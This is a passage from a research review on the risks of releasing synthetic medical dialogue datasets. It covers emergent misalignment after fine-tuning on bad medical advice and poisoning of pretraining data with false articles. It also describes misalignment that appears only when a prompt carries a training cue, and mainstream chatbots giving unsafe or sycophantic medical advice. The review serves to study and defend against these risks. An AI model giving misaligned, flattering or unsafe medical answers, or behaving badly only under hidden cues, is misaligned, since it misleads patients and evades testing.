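### Rates in smaller and larger models

Turner and colleagues (2025) reproduced emergent misalignment in open-weight models much smaller than GPT-4o, using datasets of bad medical, financial and sports advice. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the results, the effect appeared in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. A 14-billion-parameter model could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of its answers stayed coherent.

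That 40% may not come from the medical data, but later experiments measured rates for medical advice specifically. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) fine-tuned three models on Turner and colleagues' medical set. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) mixed the same data with an equal amount of ordinary chat. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) cite results by Chua and colleagues (2025) for two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.

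| Model | Parameters (billions) | Misaligned answers after training on bad medical advice | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 0–9% | Chua and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 13.0% | Saxena |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 | 12.2% | Saxena |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 14 | 22.8% | Saxena |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 14 | 28.5% | Epifano |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | about 42% | Chua and colleagues |

The rows are only roughly comparable because Saxena used eight test questions with a formatting cue from the training data, while Epifano used 56 without the cue. The comparison between the two Qwen3 models is cleaner and shows a large increase with model size.

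Schreiber and Goldstein found the same trend over a wider range. They fine-tuned 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, on reckless medical advice and had them complete 240 unfinished sentences. All 12 became misaligned, and larger models tended to become more misaligned (*r* = 0.90, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship). Insecure code produced misalignment in only 28% of their training runs. However, they point out that reckless medical advice is close in subject to test items about harm and safety. Some of the misalignment they measured may therefore be the trained behaviour itself rather than its spread to new subjects.

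Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models, excluding questions from the same domain as the training data, and found no clear relationship between a model's size and how much its behaviour worsened. Scores range from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible behaviour) and are averaged over all 13 datasets. Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565, while the much larger Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.306. Gemma-4-31B scored 0.079 and Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.001.

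The two studies cover different ranges of model size. The largest model that Domingues and colleagues tested had 70 billion parameters, while the correlation in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments with insecure code came mainly from models above 200 billion. For a small team choosing among models it can afford to fine-tune, the model family probably matters more than the size. The two newest models in the comparison were also the least affected, but Qwen3.8-27B's score may be due to an unusual design that prevents the training method from directly changing much of the model.

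### Which wrong answers do the damage

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) asked whether all bad examples contribute equally to misalignment. They used OpenAI's sets of wrong career, car and education advice, but not its health set. They estimated how strongly each training example pushed the model towards misaligned answers, then removed selected examples and retrained the model to check the estimates.

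A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the incorrect career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. The less influential examples apparently dilute the effect of the more influential ones, but a model trained only on examples with little influence still became misaligned.

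The influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, although neither trait predicted influence well. OpenAI found that subtle errors do slightly more damage, which is in some tension with this result but doesn't contradict it, because the domains and methods differ. Nobody has yet identified a property that a reviewer could look for. The influential examples also varied from model to model, so a dataset's publisher could not remove the worst ones for every future user.

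Paulo and colleagues found that training on a random 5% of the data, about 300 examples, caused as much misalignment as training on the full set. All 300 examples were wrong, with no correct advice mixed in, so the finding does not show that a dataset in which 5% of the answers are wrong would have the same effect.

Experiments that mix good and bad answers are a better guide to the effects of a flawed dataset. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset size at 6,000 and varied the share of subtly wrong health answers. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were wrong. The toxic persona feature became more active at only 5%, when the behavioural test still showed no misalignment. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports marked losses in both accuracy and safety at 10% wrong data, a lower threshold than the 25% in Wang and colleagues' behavioural test.

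Deleting some of the bad answers from a heavily contaminated set does little. When Epifano deleted half of them, the rate fell only from 28.5% to 26.3%. Correcting the bad answers worked much better.

### Misalignment that appears only in some contexts

Tests can miss emergent misalignment if their questions lack a cue that appeared in the training data. Saxena trained three models on bad medical advice in which every question ended with an instruction to put the reply between a pair of tags. When test questions included the same instruction, the models gave misaligned answers 12.2% to 22.8% of the time. Without it, the rate was 0.0% to 1.0%.

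The models had learned to connect the bad behaviour with the cue even though they never saw a good example without it. The exact words were not essential, since one of the models still gave misaligned answers about 10% and 11% of the time with two rephrased instructions. The bad behaviour was less limited to the cue for bad financial advice, where the models misbehaved in 6% to 16% of answers without it.

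*Conditional misalignment* (2026) tests three common remedies, including diluting the bad examples with benign ones. It finds that models can pass standard tests after these remedies but still misbehave when a prompt contains certain cues.

In a medical chatbot, the consultation might be the cue for bad behavior. A model trained on flawed dialogues could behave normally when a tester asks about politics or money, but badly when the prompt is a patient describing symptoms to a doctor. None of these experiments tested this, but the possibility is a good reason to evaluate a medical model with prompts in the format of its training data.

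### False medical text in pretraining

Wrong medical text can also enter a model much earlier, during pretraining. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, January 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced a small part of The Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models, with false medical articles. They then trained new models on the altered collection.

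Replacing 0.001% of the training text, or one word in 100,000, made a model more likely to repeat medical errors. TechSpot reports that at that level, over 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information, but this figure is hard to interpret without the error rate of a model trained on clean text, which TechSpot does not give. Instruction tuning after pretraining did not undo the effect of the replaced text.

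The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* shows that the research team trained its own models, with 1.3 billion and 4 billion parameters. NYU Langone, the hospital where the study's senior author works, instead describes the team as injecting misinformation into popular models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. The models the team trained are small by current standards, and the study did not measure whether such a tiny share of false text would affect a much larger model in the same way.

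Standard medical benchmarks did not distinguish the corrupted models from clean ones, and details in the supplement help to explain why. The benchmarks were multiple-choice tests, and the team scored each model on the option to which it gave the highest probability, but reviewers assessed harm by reading passages the models had written freely. A model can pick the right option from a list and still make a false claim when writing its own answer. The false articles also covered a limited set of topics, while the exams range across medicine, so few exam questions would have touched the corrupted material.

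Epifano found the same problem with exam benchmarks after fine-tuning. Every version of the model scored within one point of the original on MedQA and on the clinical parts of another exam benchmark. But when a grader rated the models' written answers to medical questions out of 100, the scores varied by more than 50 points. A developer who tests a medical chatbot only with exam questions would miss almost all of this variation.

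Alber and colleagues proposed a different check, which compares a model's output with a knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and the relationships between them. Their graph had 21,706 concepts and 416,302 relationships, which software extracted from the medical literature. GPT-4 breaks the text into simple claims that each relate two concepts, such as "this drug treats this disease." The program then looks for each claim in the graph and flags the passage if a claim has no match.

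The check caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful passages caught with the share of flags that were correct, was 85.7%. Together the two figures imply that about one flag in five was a false alarm. The check is accurate enough to select passages for a clinician to review, but not to delete them automatically. It also checks only what a text states, so it would miss a dialogue in which a doctor fails to send a patient with chest pain to hospital.

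### Accidental errors in published dialogues

Published clinical dialogues contain errors, such as a cure for an incurable disease in GPT-4o's Japanese consultations, but nobody wrote the dialogues to be harmful. MedSynth's dialogues have no clinicians' grades, so the share of wrong advice in them is unknown and can't be compared with the 10% and 25% thresholds from the mixing experiments.

The persona explanation suggests that accidental errors would cause less emergent misalignment than planted ones. According to this explanation, training strengthens a malicious character because that character makes the answers in the training data more likely. If 95% of the answers are sound, the same character would make most of them less likely, which would increase the loss. Mistakes by a well-meaning writer also follow no consistent pattern. For example, a diagnosis based on a test that nobody ordered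 looks like carelessness, and a malicious character would do little to help the model predict such mistakes.

The argument is plausible but untested. The toxic persona feature rose when 5% of the answers were wrong, which is some evidence against relying on the argument too heavily, though those answers were deliberately wrong. Wang and colleagues also saw mild misalignment in GPT-4o after brief training on ordinary human-written data, when the model had become slightly incoherent, so deliberate errors are evidently not the only possible cause of misalignment.

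The 0.001% figure from the *Nature Medicine* study does not apply to fine-tuning on a set of dialogues. It is a share of an enormous collection, most of it unrelated to the targeted topics, so the false articles made up a much larger share of the text on those topics. In comparison, 0.001% of MedSynth's 10,035 dialogues would be a tenth of one dialogue. The figure is more relevant if a published set ends up in the pretraining data of later models, where a repeated error about a rare disease might make up a good part of the text on that disease.

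If the errors are accidental, the chatbot is more likely to repeat them than to develop a hidden persona. Exam scores and tests using lists of dangerous requests would probably not reveal these errors, so a builder would need clinicians to read the chatbot's written answers to ordinary patients' questions.

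## How much does an open release add to the risk?

The marginal risk of an open release is the risk it adds to what people could already do. Someone who builds an unsafe medical chatbot with an open dialogue set might have built much the same chatbot without it. For synthetic medical dialogues, the added risk is probably small from people who want to deceive patients, because they have easy alternatives. It is probably larger from careless developers, who may retrain a reasonably safe model only because a ready-made dataset exists.

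### The marginal-risk test

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposes a six-step test for the release of open-weight models. An analyst identifies the threat and who is behind it, then describes the risk and defences that exist without the release. Next, the analyst looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily new defences could contain it, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier misuse studies against these steps and found six incomplete.

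Their two worked examples had different results. Open models added little risk when used to find software flaws, because attackers have long had automated tools and defenders can use the same models. They added considerable risk when used to make fake sexual images. People could already fake such images with Photoshop, but fine-tuned open models let non-experts make them of specific people on an ordinary laptop. A new tool can evidently add a lot of risk by greatly reducing the skill required, even if an older tool does the same job.

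The test needs two changes to fit a dataset. First, it should compare the chatbots a builder would make with and without the dataset, because a dataset does nothing until somebody trains a model on it. Second, it should cover builders who harm patients by accident, because Kapoor and colleagues consider only deliberate misuse. An analyst has to ask who the builder is, what that person could do without the dataset, what the dataset changes, and which defences remain.

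How much risk an open release adds depends on who uses it. The user could be a developer who wants to help patients but knows little about safety, a company that skips clinical review to save money, or a person who wants patients to believe they are talking to a doctor.

One weakness of the test is that it assesses each release separately. Each new collection adds little to those already public, so every release in a long series could pass even if the series as a whole made a large difference.

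### What builders can already use

The quickest alternative is to write a system prompt that tells a general chatbot to speak as a doctor, which needs no training data. The chatbot keeps most of its trained refusals, but a builder who doesn't want them can download an open-weight medical model. Three of those in the MedHarm tests gave unsafe content in more than 60% of their answers, without training on further dialogues.

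Real consultations are also public, in MedDialog and in collections from the site HealthCareMagic. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) adds threads in which physicians answered real patients' questions over several turns. One of its experiments used 238 threads with 948 question-and-answer pairs, about four per thread.

The third alternative is to have a general model write new dialogues. OpenAI's models wrote NoteChat and MedSynth, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the 3,000 therapy conversations in *Thousand Voices of Trauma* (BN, Sherrill and colleagues, 2025). Commercial models therefore evidently produce this kind of text on request.

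The cost is easy to estimate, because companies charge by the token, a word or fragment of a word. Rezaie Mianroodi and colleagues give an average length of 1,070 tokens for MedSynth's dialogues. Suppose a builder sends 1,000 tokens of instructions for each dialogue and gets back one of that length. Ten thousand dialogues then use 10 million tokens of input and 10.7 million of output:

$$\text{cost} = 10 \times p_{\text{in}} + 10.7 \times p_{\text{out}}$$

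Both prices are in dollars per million tokens. The table uses the standard rates from OpenAI's *Flagship models* as of November 2026 and the off-peak rates from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* as of September 2026.

| Model | Input price | Output price | Input cost | Output cost | Total for 10,000 dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.22 | $0.66 | $2.20 | $7.06 | about $9 |
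| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.66 | $1.98 | $6.60 | $21.19 | about $28 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $20.00 | $107.00 | $127 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 | $80.00 | $428.00 | $508 |

Using a model that reasons at length before writing, or a more careful method, would cost several times more. Rezaie Mianroodi and colleagues spent about $4,500 on MedSynth, or $0.45 per pair, because their pipeline has many more steps. A builder who only wants a chatbot that sounds like a doctor can skip most of those steps.

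Checking synthetic text costs more than generating it. *A Multi-Agent Pipeline for Source-Grounded Synthetic Note Generation from Longitudinal Structured EHR* (2026), which covers clinical notes rather than dialogues, reports that each note cost two cents to generate and another 7.6 cents for other models to evaluate. Neither figure includes human review. If a clinician spent five minutes on each of 10,000 dialogues, the review would take about 833 hours, or roughly five months of full-time work.

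### What a good dialogue set still adds

An open dataset saves a builder a great deal if clinicians have already reviewed its dialogues. Clinicians did not review MedSynth's dialogues, so the dataset mainly saves a builder a few thousand dollars and the effort of designing the method.

A good set can also teach a model to take a patient's history. MedSynth's dialogues average 47 turns and NoteChat's 27, which is long enough for the doctor to ask a series of questions before giving advice. Exam questions contain no such exchanges, and the threads in *ThReadMed-QA* are much shorter.

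A therapist's manner is easier to copy than the clinical work, though. *How Real Are Synthetic Therapy Conversations?* (2025) compares 200 real sessions of prolonged exposure, a treatment in which trauma patients revisit the memory in a controlled way, with 200 synthetic ones from *Thousand Voices of Trauma*. According to the summary by BN, Sherrill and colleagues in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026), the two sets had almost the same readability scores but differed in how often and when the therapist checked the patient's distress. A model trained on the synthetic sessions could therefore sound like a therapist but fail to check the patient's distress when it should.

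How much a released dataset helps with rare diseases depends on how researchers chose its cases. MedSynth covers only the 2,000 or so most frequent of 54,985 diagnosis codes. NoteChat's case reports probably cover rare diseases better, since journals often publish case reports because the case is unusual. A builder who asked a model for 10,000 consultations would probably get the same common complaints repeatedly.

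An open release could make the most difference in smaller languages. A builder working in an Indian language, for example, has few real consultations to use instead. Existing guardrails may also be weaker in these languages. Banerjee and colleagues (2025), whom BN and colleagues cite, found that attacks on models succeeded 9% of the time in English and 69% when prompts mixed languages, with rates above 90% in Arabic and Hindi contexts. Still, Stolte and Fetzer spent very little on their German dialogues, and a builder might get usable text in other languages just as cheaply.

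### Does a convincing medical manner raise trust in wrong answers?

Training a chatbot on medical dialogues could make it more dangerous, even if its answers got no worse, if sounding like a doctor made patients more likely to believe its wrong answers. The experiments suggest that people readily believe wrong answers even when the chatbot doesn't sound like a doctor, and that a friendly tone can matter more than a professional one.

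Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, showed 300 people questions from a telemedicine site with answers written by doctors or by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Four physicians had sorted the GPT-3 answers by accuracy. Participants who did not know the source judged 87% of the low-accuracy answers valid, compared with 81% of the doctors' answers, and rated both about equally trustworthy. Being told that a doctor had written an answer raised trust in the accurate GPT-3 answers but not in the inaccurate ones.

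The low-accuracy group included answers that most of the physicians had marked "maybe", so many of the answers in it were doubtful rather than dangerous. The participants were also only imagining themselves as patients. Even so, a general model from several years ago was persuasive without being trained on a dialogue set.

*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) found no measurable difference in how often people changed a diagnosis after hearing an AI's recommendation in a flat synthetic voice or in one with breaths and hesitations. The 81 participants diagnosed an invented patient, heard the recommendation and could then change their minds. They did so in 45.7% of trials where the AI disagreed with them and 1.2% of trials where it agreed. Both voices gave the same reasons, so the experiment tested the effect of sound, not clinical wording.

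Wording strongly affected how often health workers followed a chatbot's wrong advice in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2025). In the study, 61 community health workers in rural India saw the same health content in four styles. When the chatbot spoke like a fellow worker and told stories about colleagues, they followed 90% of its wrong advice in clear-cut cases and 100% in ambiguous ones. When it spoke for the health department, they followed 9% (one of 11) and 7% (one of 14). The groups were tiny, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

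The official tone seems to have worked as a warning. One worker said she slowed down, compared the advice with what she already knew, and found the mistake. A patient with no medical training could not make that comparison, so the tone may not protect the public in the same way.

The bigger problem for patients may be advice that matches what they expect from a doctor. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026) showed 100 adults in Bangalore two chatbots that reached the same correct diagnosis. One followed treatment guidelines, and the other over-prescribed, for example by giving antibiotics for a cold. Overall, 54% preferred the over-prescribing chatbot, which is not a clear majority in a sample of 100, but 72% of those without a degree preferred it. Some described it as more like a doctor, although the two conversations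 were otherwise nearly identical.

The preference reversed when the guideline-following chatbot briefly explained why it was not prescribing the expected drug. Of another 100 people who saw this version, 85% preferred that chatbot. So training on dialogues in which doctors explain why they won't prescribe a drug might make good advice easier to accept.

Even physicians can be misled by a wrong answer that seems well supported. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians who had the right answer resisted incorrect AI advice 92% of the time when they saw no supporting citation, but only 35% of the time when they thought a cited source supported it.

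Training a model to sound warm may also change what it says. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) cites research by Ibrahim and colleagues in which models trained to be warmer agreed with users' incorrect beliefs more often. Synthetic consultations contain plenty of reassurance, so training on them could plausibly have this effect. However, the difference in trust that Wadhwa and colleagues found came from wording alone, and a builder can get friendly wording from a system prompt without further training.

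### Mainstream chatbots also fail

A comparison of chatbots trained with and without a dataset would be misleading if it assumed that the one trained without it was safe. *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) tested eight mainstream models on 500 invented conversations, using scenarios reviewed by two physicians. In each conversation, a user with a serious condition, such as a dental abscess with facial swelling, says they intend to treat it themselves and asks for medication advice. The user then pursues the same aim in two fixed follow-up questions, worded differently.

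A reply counted as unsafe if it advanced the user's plan, such as by naming a drug, giving a dose or helping the user obtain a medicine. It still counted as unsafe if it included a warning. By this measure, 71.6% of the 4,000 conversations contained at least one unsafe reply.

| Model | Unsafe first reply (%) | At least one unsafe reply in three (%) | Became unsafe after a safe first reply (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
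| Grok 4.3 | 14.8 | 35.6 | 24.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.2 | 49.0 | 38.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0 | 58.8 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.4 | 74.2 | 67.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33.8 | 80.8 | 70.9 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 24.8 | 86.6 | 81.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.0 | 90.6 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8 | 97.2 | 96.2 |
| All eight | 26.4 | 71.6 | 61.4 |

The automated grader that labelled the replies slightly undercounted unsafe guidance. On 400 conversations that two physicians also labelled, it found unsafe guidance in 66.0% and they found it in 70.5%. Jamil and Schmitt used no system prompt, so a company's health service built on the same models could do better. The conversations were designed to be difficult, so the rates don't estimate how often real patients get dangerous advice.

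Other tests show mainstream models failing to correct patients' mistakes. *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026) cites Zhu and colleagues' Cancer-Myth test, in which no leading model corrected false assumptions in cancer questions more than 43% of the time.

These results lower the estimated marginal risk of a dataset only in situations where the starting model already fails. Fine-tuning could hardly make Gemini 2.5 Pro do worse on these conversations, but Grok 4.3 gave no unsafe reply in almost two-thirds of them, and fine-tuning could make a model like that considerably less safe. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was also almost completely safe on MedHarm before fine-tuning. A model can be good at refusing to help a poisoner and still give in to a patient with an abscess, so a dataset might add a lot of risk in the first situation and almost none in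 the second.

### What the dataset changes for each builder

An open dialogue set adds the most risk when the developer is careless. Without one, a careless developer would probably put a system prompt on a general chatbot and keep its trained refusals, imperfect as they are. An open set makes fine-tuning look like the professional choice, but fine-tuning can weaken those refusals while making the chatbot sound more like a doctor. Fine-tuning on a private set generated for $127 would have the same effect, but a developer with no particular plan to train a model is unlikely to generate one. The main defence is safety testing before launch, which careless developers tend to skip.

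The dataset makes much less difference to the company cutting costs. Saving a few hundred or even a few thousand dollars is minor next to the cost of running a health service, and the expense the company wants to avoid is clinical review. If it can't find an open dataset, it can generate an unreviewed one. A release that clinicians had checked might even improve its chatbot. Its customers, business partners and insurers can also demand evidence of testing, whatever data it used.

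People who want to deceive patients gain the least from an open release. They need a chatbot that claims to be a doctor and tells people what they want to hear, and they can already get one with a prompt or an existing open-weight medical model. The most likely exception is a language in which current models write unconvincing medical conversations.

Trained refusals offer little protection against a deceiver, who can choose a model that lacks them. Websites can still remove the chatbot, and a patient may still need a prescription before acting on its advice, though pharmacies don't always require one. In a review of 162 studies cited by Jamil and Schmitt, Li and colleagues (2023) estimated that pharmacies supplied antibiotics without a prescription in 63.4% of the encounters that researchers assessed.

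These judgements rest on what each builder would plausibly do. Researchers could test them by asking developers to build a health chatbot, giving a randomly chosen half of them a dialogue set, and comparing the finished chatbots on the same patients' questions. Kapoor and colleagues cite two broadly similar studies on biological weapons, which found that language models did not significantly increase access to dangerous information beyond what the internet provides. The results could easily be different for careless developers and dialogue sets, because the harm would come from a change in the builder's choices rather than from new information.

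### Tracing real harm to a dataset

To blame a dialogue set for an injury, an investigator would need to know which data trained the chatbot, what it told the patient, and what it would have said without that data. The best-known case, the 2024 suicide of a 14-year-old user in which a Character.AI chatbot was implicated, does not provide this evidence. BN and colleagues mention the case but do not connect it to any dialogue set.

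Harm can also come from a chatbot's instructions. BN and colleagues cite simulations by Qiu and colleagues (2025), in which 34.4% of conversations between simulated vulnerable users and popular character-based chatbots led to measurable psychological deterioration. Written descriptions largely define these characters, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of training data. The failures in *TAF-MED* don't involve a builder's dataset either, because the models were the companies' own and the pressure came from the user's questions.

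Reported incidents would be an unreliable guide to how many actually occur. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the developer of an open-weight model normally can't see how people use it. The builder of a chatbot may never say what it was trained on, and a patient who followed bad advice may not mention the chatbot to anyone.

### What openness makes possible

The patients in *How Real Are Synthetic Therapy Conversations?* consented to the research, but the recordings still cannot be shared outside the team for privacy reasons. *Thousand Voices of Trauma* instead gives outsiders synthetic conversations with 500 invented clients, each in six phases of a treatment session. The clients vary widely in age, background and kind of trauma.

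The dataset's quality is uneven. Seven therapists who read two of the transcripts for BN and colleagues praised the detail in what the patients said, but three rated the sessions "not appropriate" and the other four only "somewhat appropriate". Those ratings are a reason to be cautious about training a therapist chatbot on the dataset, but they matter less if researchers use it to test one.

Synthetic patients have their clearest ethical advantage in testing, because nobody should put a traumatised person in front of an untested chatbot to see what goes wrong. BN and colleagues tested four models on 250 scenarios based on prolonged exposure therapy. All four got near-perfect scores of 0.91 to 1.00 for acknowledging the patient's feelings, but in the most severe cases three of them scored only 0.22 to 0.33 for therapeutic appropriateness. The models often interrupted the treatment with calming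 exercises, false reassurance or crisis hotline numbers. Some of this behaviour would have raised their scores on a test that only counted refusals and warnings.

Openness also lets outsiders inspect the data. Kapoor and colleagues note that researchers need access to a model's training data to trace the source of its biases. If publishers withheld their dialogue sets, many builders would generate their own, which outsiders couldn't check for errors.

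Poorer hospitals and universities could benefit from data that needs no legal agreement, and they can use it with an open-weight model on their own computers without sending patients' details to a company. But if a deceiver can generate a replacement for an open dataset for $127, so can a university, which makes the release less useful to both. The university can't easily replace five months of a clinician's reading, or a common set of test cases that lets it compare its results with other people's. Careful builders benefit much more from that work than deceivers do, so the case for release is strongest for datasets that clinicians have checked.

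## What dual-use concerns have been raised about health datasets?

A resource is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Synthetic medical dialogues qualify because developers could use them to train either a note-taking tool for a clinic or a chatbot that poses as a doctor. Medical textbooks also qualify, so the label alone doesn't show that a release is dangerous. Most writing on synthetic health data is about privacy, which is a separate problem. A few research teams warn that people could misuse their datasets, but they usually spend only a few sentences on the risk and still publish the data openly.

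### Privacy protection does not prevent misuse

Susser, Schiff and colleagues (2024) explain in *Synthetic Health Data* that a generator can violate privacy by copying its source records too closely and revealing details about small groups of patients. Even statistics about a whole group can hurt someone. For example, a life insurer might wrongly decide that a customer resembles people who became seriously ill, and raise the premium. The essay's other main concerns are inaccurate data, bias and gaps in regulation.

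The dual-use risks of a health dataset extend to people who may have no connection with the data, such as a patient who later takes advice from a chatbot trained on it. Making the data more private would not protect that patient, because a dataset with no private information can still help someone build the chatbot.

Researchers can also roughly measure privacy. In *Mimicking clinical trials with synthetic acute myeloid leukemia patients*, Eckardt, Hahn and colleagues (2024) used the records of 1,606 people with this blood cancer to generate two synthetic groups of the same size, and published both. No synthetic patient exactly matched a real one. In one group, a synthetic patient differed from the closest real patient in the training data by 8.70 variables on average, and from the closest patient kept out of training by 8.86. If the model had memorised its training patients, the first number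 would have been much smaller than the second. Misuse has no equivalent calculation because it depends on what other people later do with the data.

Eckardt and colleagues present synthetic data as a way around the privacy and regulatory barriers that keep medical data in large institutions. Projects that use it may also avoid review by an ethics board. Susser and colleagues say it is unclear whether making or using synthetic data counts as research on human subjects under the Common Rule, the US regulation that gives these boards their authority. The boards have never been a strong check on misuse, though, because under the same regulation they are not supposed to count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings as a risk of the research.

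Susser and colleagues suggest that researchers could write statements of anticipated impact and show their plans to the communities a dataset might affect. They admit that identifying those communities may be hard. It would be especially hard for a dialogue dataset, because the people at risk are the users of chatbots that nobody has built yet.

### Chemical and biological data

Concern about dual use is much older in biology and chemistry. In 2011, a US advisory board asked two journals to withhold details of experiments that had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. The board feared the methods would help someone make a dangerous virus. It approved revised versions of both papers the following year.

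Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues raised a similar concern about machine learning in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). Their model normally used toxicity predictions to avoid poisonous compounds, but they changed it to search for them. Within six hours it had generated about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including known chemical weapons. The team made none of them, and a prediction does not prove that a molecule is toxic or that anyone could make it. The model could do this because drug developers collect toxicity data to keep patients safe. Data collected to prevent harm can often be misused in this way.

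Biosecurity researchers have proposed grading biological data by how much it would help a model predict or design dangerous traits in a pathogen. Most data would stay open, and only the most dangerous grades would need controlled access. This compromise is attractive if most of the danger lies in a small part of the data, such as measurements of what makes a virus spread more easily.

### Why ordinary medical dialogues are different

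The risk in a set of ordinary consultations comes from what a model learns from thousands of them together, so removing the most dangerous ones would not help much. An invented conversation about a sore throat contains little that isn't in a pharmacy leaflet, and a reviewer who graded MedSynth's dialogues one at a time would probably give nearly all of them the lowest risk grade.

An unsafe chatbot would more likely harm patients one at a time, whereas a chemical weapon could kill many people at once. The maker of a chemical weapon would have to intend that harm, but a chatbot's builder could harm patients through carelessness, so screening dataset users for malicious intent would miss such builders.

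Some medical datasets resemble the chemical case because they contain individually harmful entries, such as the dangerous questions in MedHarm or the deliberately wrong medical advice used in misalignment experiments. A grading scheme could handle those entries. For ordinary dialogues, a grade would be more informative if researchers trained a standard model on the whole dataset and measured how its refusals and warnings changed.

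### What dataset authors warn about

In *LifeBench*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a dataset for testing how well AI systems remember a user's life. It contains a year of simulated messages, calendar entries, exercise records and other phone data for each of ten invented people. The researchers warn that others could use such data to train surveillance or manipulation systems, invent personas for deceiving people, or create fake identities for fraud. They say they reduce these risks with documentation, appeals for responsible use and a licence that prohibits harmful use, but add that "we cannot fully prevent misuse".

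The licence Cheng and colleagues name is Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that doesn't prohibit harmful use. Their dataset is probably a minor concern, because data on ten invented people is of little use to a fraudster. The software they released with it matters more, because it can generate another year of someone's life in about eight hours, and they invite others to use it at scale. The same distinction applies to medical dialogues. NoteChat published its code and prompts along with its conversations, so anyone can use the method to make more.

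A dataset made to help detect health misinformation may also help people write it. In *MisSynth*, Poliakov and Shvai (2025) had GPT-5 write 901 examples of faulty reasoning about real scientific articles, each labelled with the type of error. Training on these examples made models much better at naming the errors in a separate test. A small Llama model's F1 score rose from 0.33 to 0.71, above the 0.65 that earlier researchers reported for GPT-4. Poliakov and Shvai warn that malicious actors could use the same data to spread health misinformation more effectively. They also say that no health professional reviewed the data.

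The warning is reasonable, since a writer of health misinformation needs plausible bad arguments about real studies. But GPT-5 wrote these examples on request, so such a writer could get new ones on any topic without the dataset. Poliakov and Shvai measured the benefit on a test of 454 examples but did not measure the risk. Their evidence for the benefit is much stronger than anyone's evidence for the harm, which could mean that the harm is small or that nobody has looked for it.

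In *NoteChat*, Wang and colleagues warn that a "physician bot" trained on their conversations could give inaccurate answers or repeat biases in the text, and that one trained on unusual cases might treat people with common illnesses too aggressively. They had tried to limit this second risk by telling the model to leave out exceptionally rare cases. None of these harms requires a malicious developer. For a set of ordinary dialogues, this warning may be more useful than a list of criminal uses, because a careless developer could learn from it what to test.

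Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations*, go further and name a use they consider inappropriate. They generated 16,500 short case histories of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) for 500 invented people. For a third of the histories, they gave the model a diagram of how the person's memories, beliefs and habits kept the disorder going. A hundred clinicians read a sample without knowing how each history was produced. They judged 85% of the diagram-based histories to be human-written, compared with 22% of those generated from demographic details alone.

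Oren and colleagues treat this realism as an ethical problem as well as a success. They ask distributors to label every case permanently as synthetic, because a teacher or developer might mistake an unlabelled case for a description of a real patient. They support using the cases to train clinicians and test language models, but consider them inappropriate for training models that support decisions about patients' care. Such a model would reproduce the tendencies of the models that wrote the cases. It would also reflect a single theory of PTSD, which researchers have tested mainly on Western patients and which does not cover the more complex forms of the disorder.

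The rule against training clinical models is the clearest limit on use in any of these papers, and its reasons are specific enough for a developer to check. However, the data carries a CC BY 4.0 licence, which permits any use that credits the source, and a developer who downloads the files without reading the paper may never learn of the rule. An ethics committee approved the study of clinicians, the only part that involved human participants, so the rule was the team's own judgement.

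### The argument for publishing *Medical Malice*

*Medical Malice* (D'addario, 2025) defends open release at greater length. The dataset contains 214,219 requests in Brazilian Portuguese that a chatbot in Brazil's public health service should refuse. Typical subjects are jumping the queue for surgery, false medical certificates, overpriced purchasing and discrimination against patients. D'addario wants developers to use the requests to find and fix weaknesses in chatbots whose safety training covers only general harms such as violence and hate speech. Each request comes with an English explanation of why it is unethical, so that a model can learn the reason for refusing as well as the refusal itself.

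Grok-4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, wrote all the requests in the roles of 12 kinds of wrongdoer, including a corrupt administrator, a dishonest patient and a disgruntled employee. D'addario chose it because an earlier version was known for weak safeguards. Grok-4 was supposed to produce 250,000 requests, but D'addario removed about 14% of its output because it was badly formatted or a refusal.

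D'addario acknowledges that the dataset is dual-use but gives three main reasons for publishing it: it contains no answers, wrongdoers already know the material, and AI developers are unfamiliar with it.

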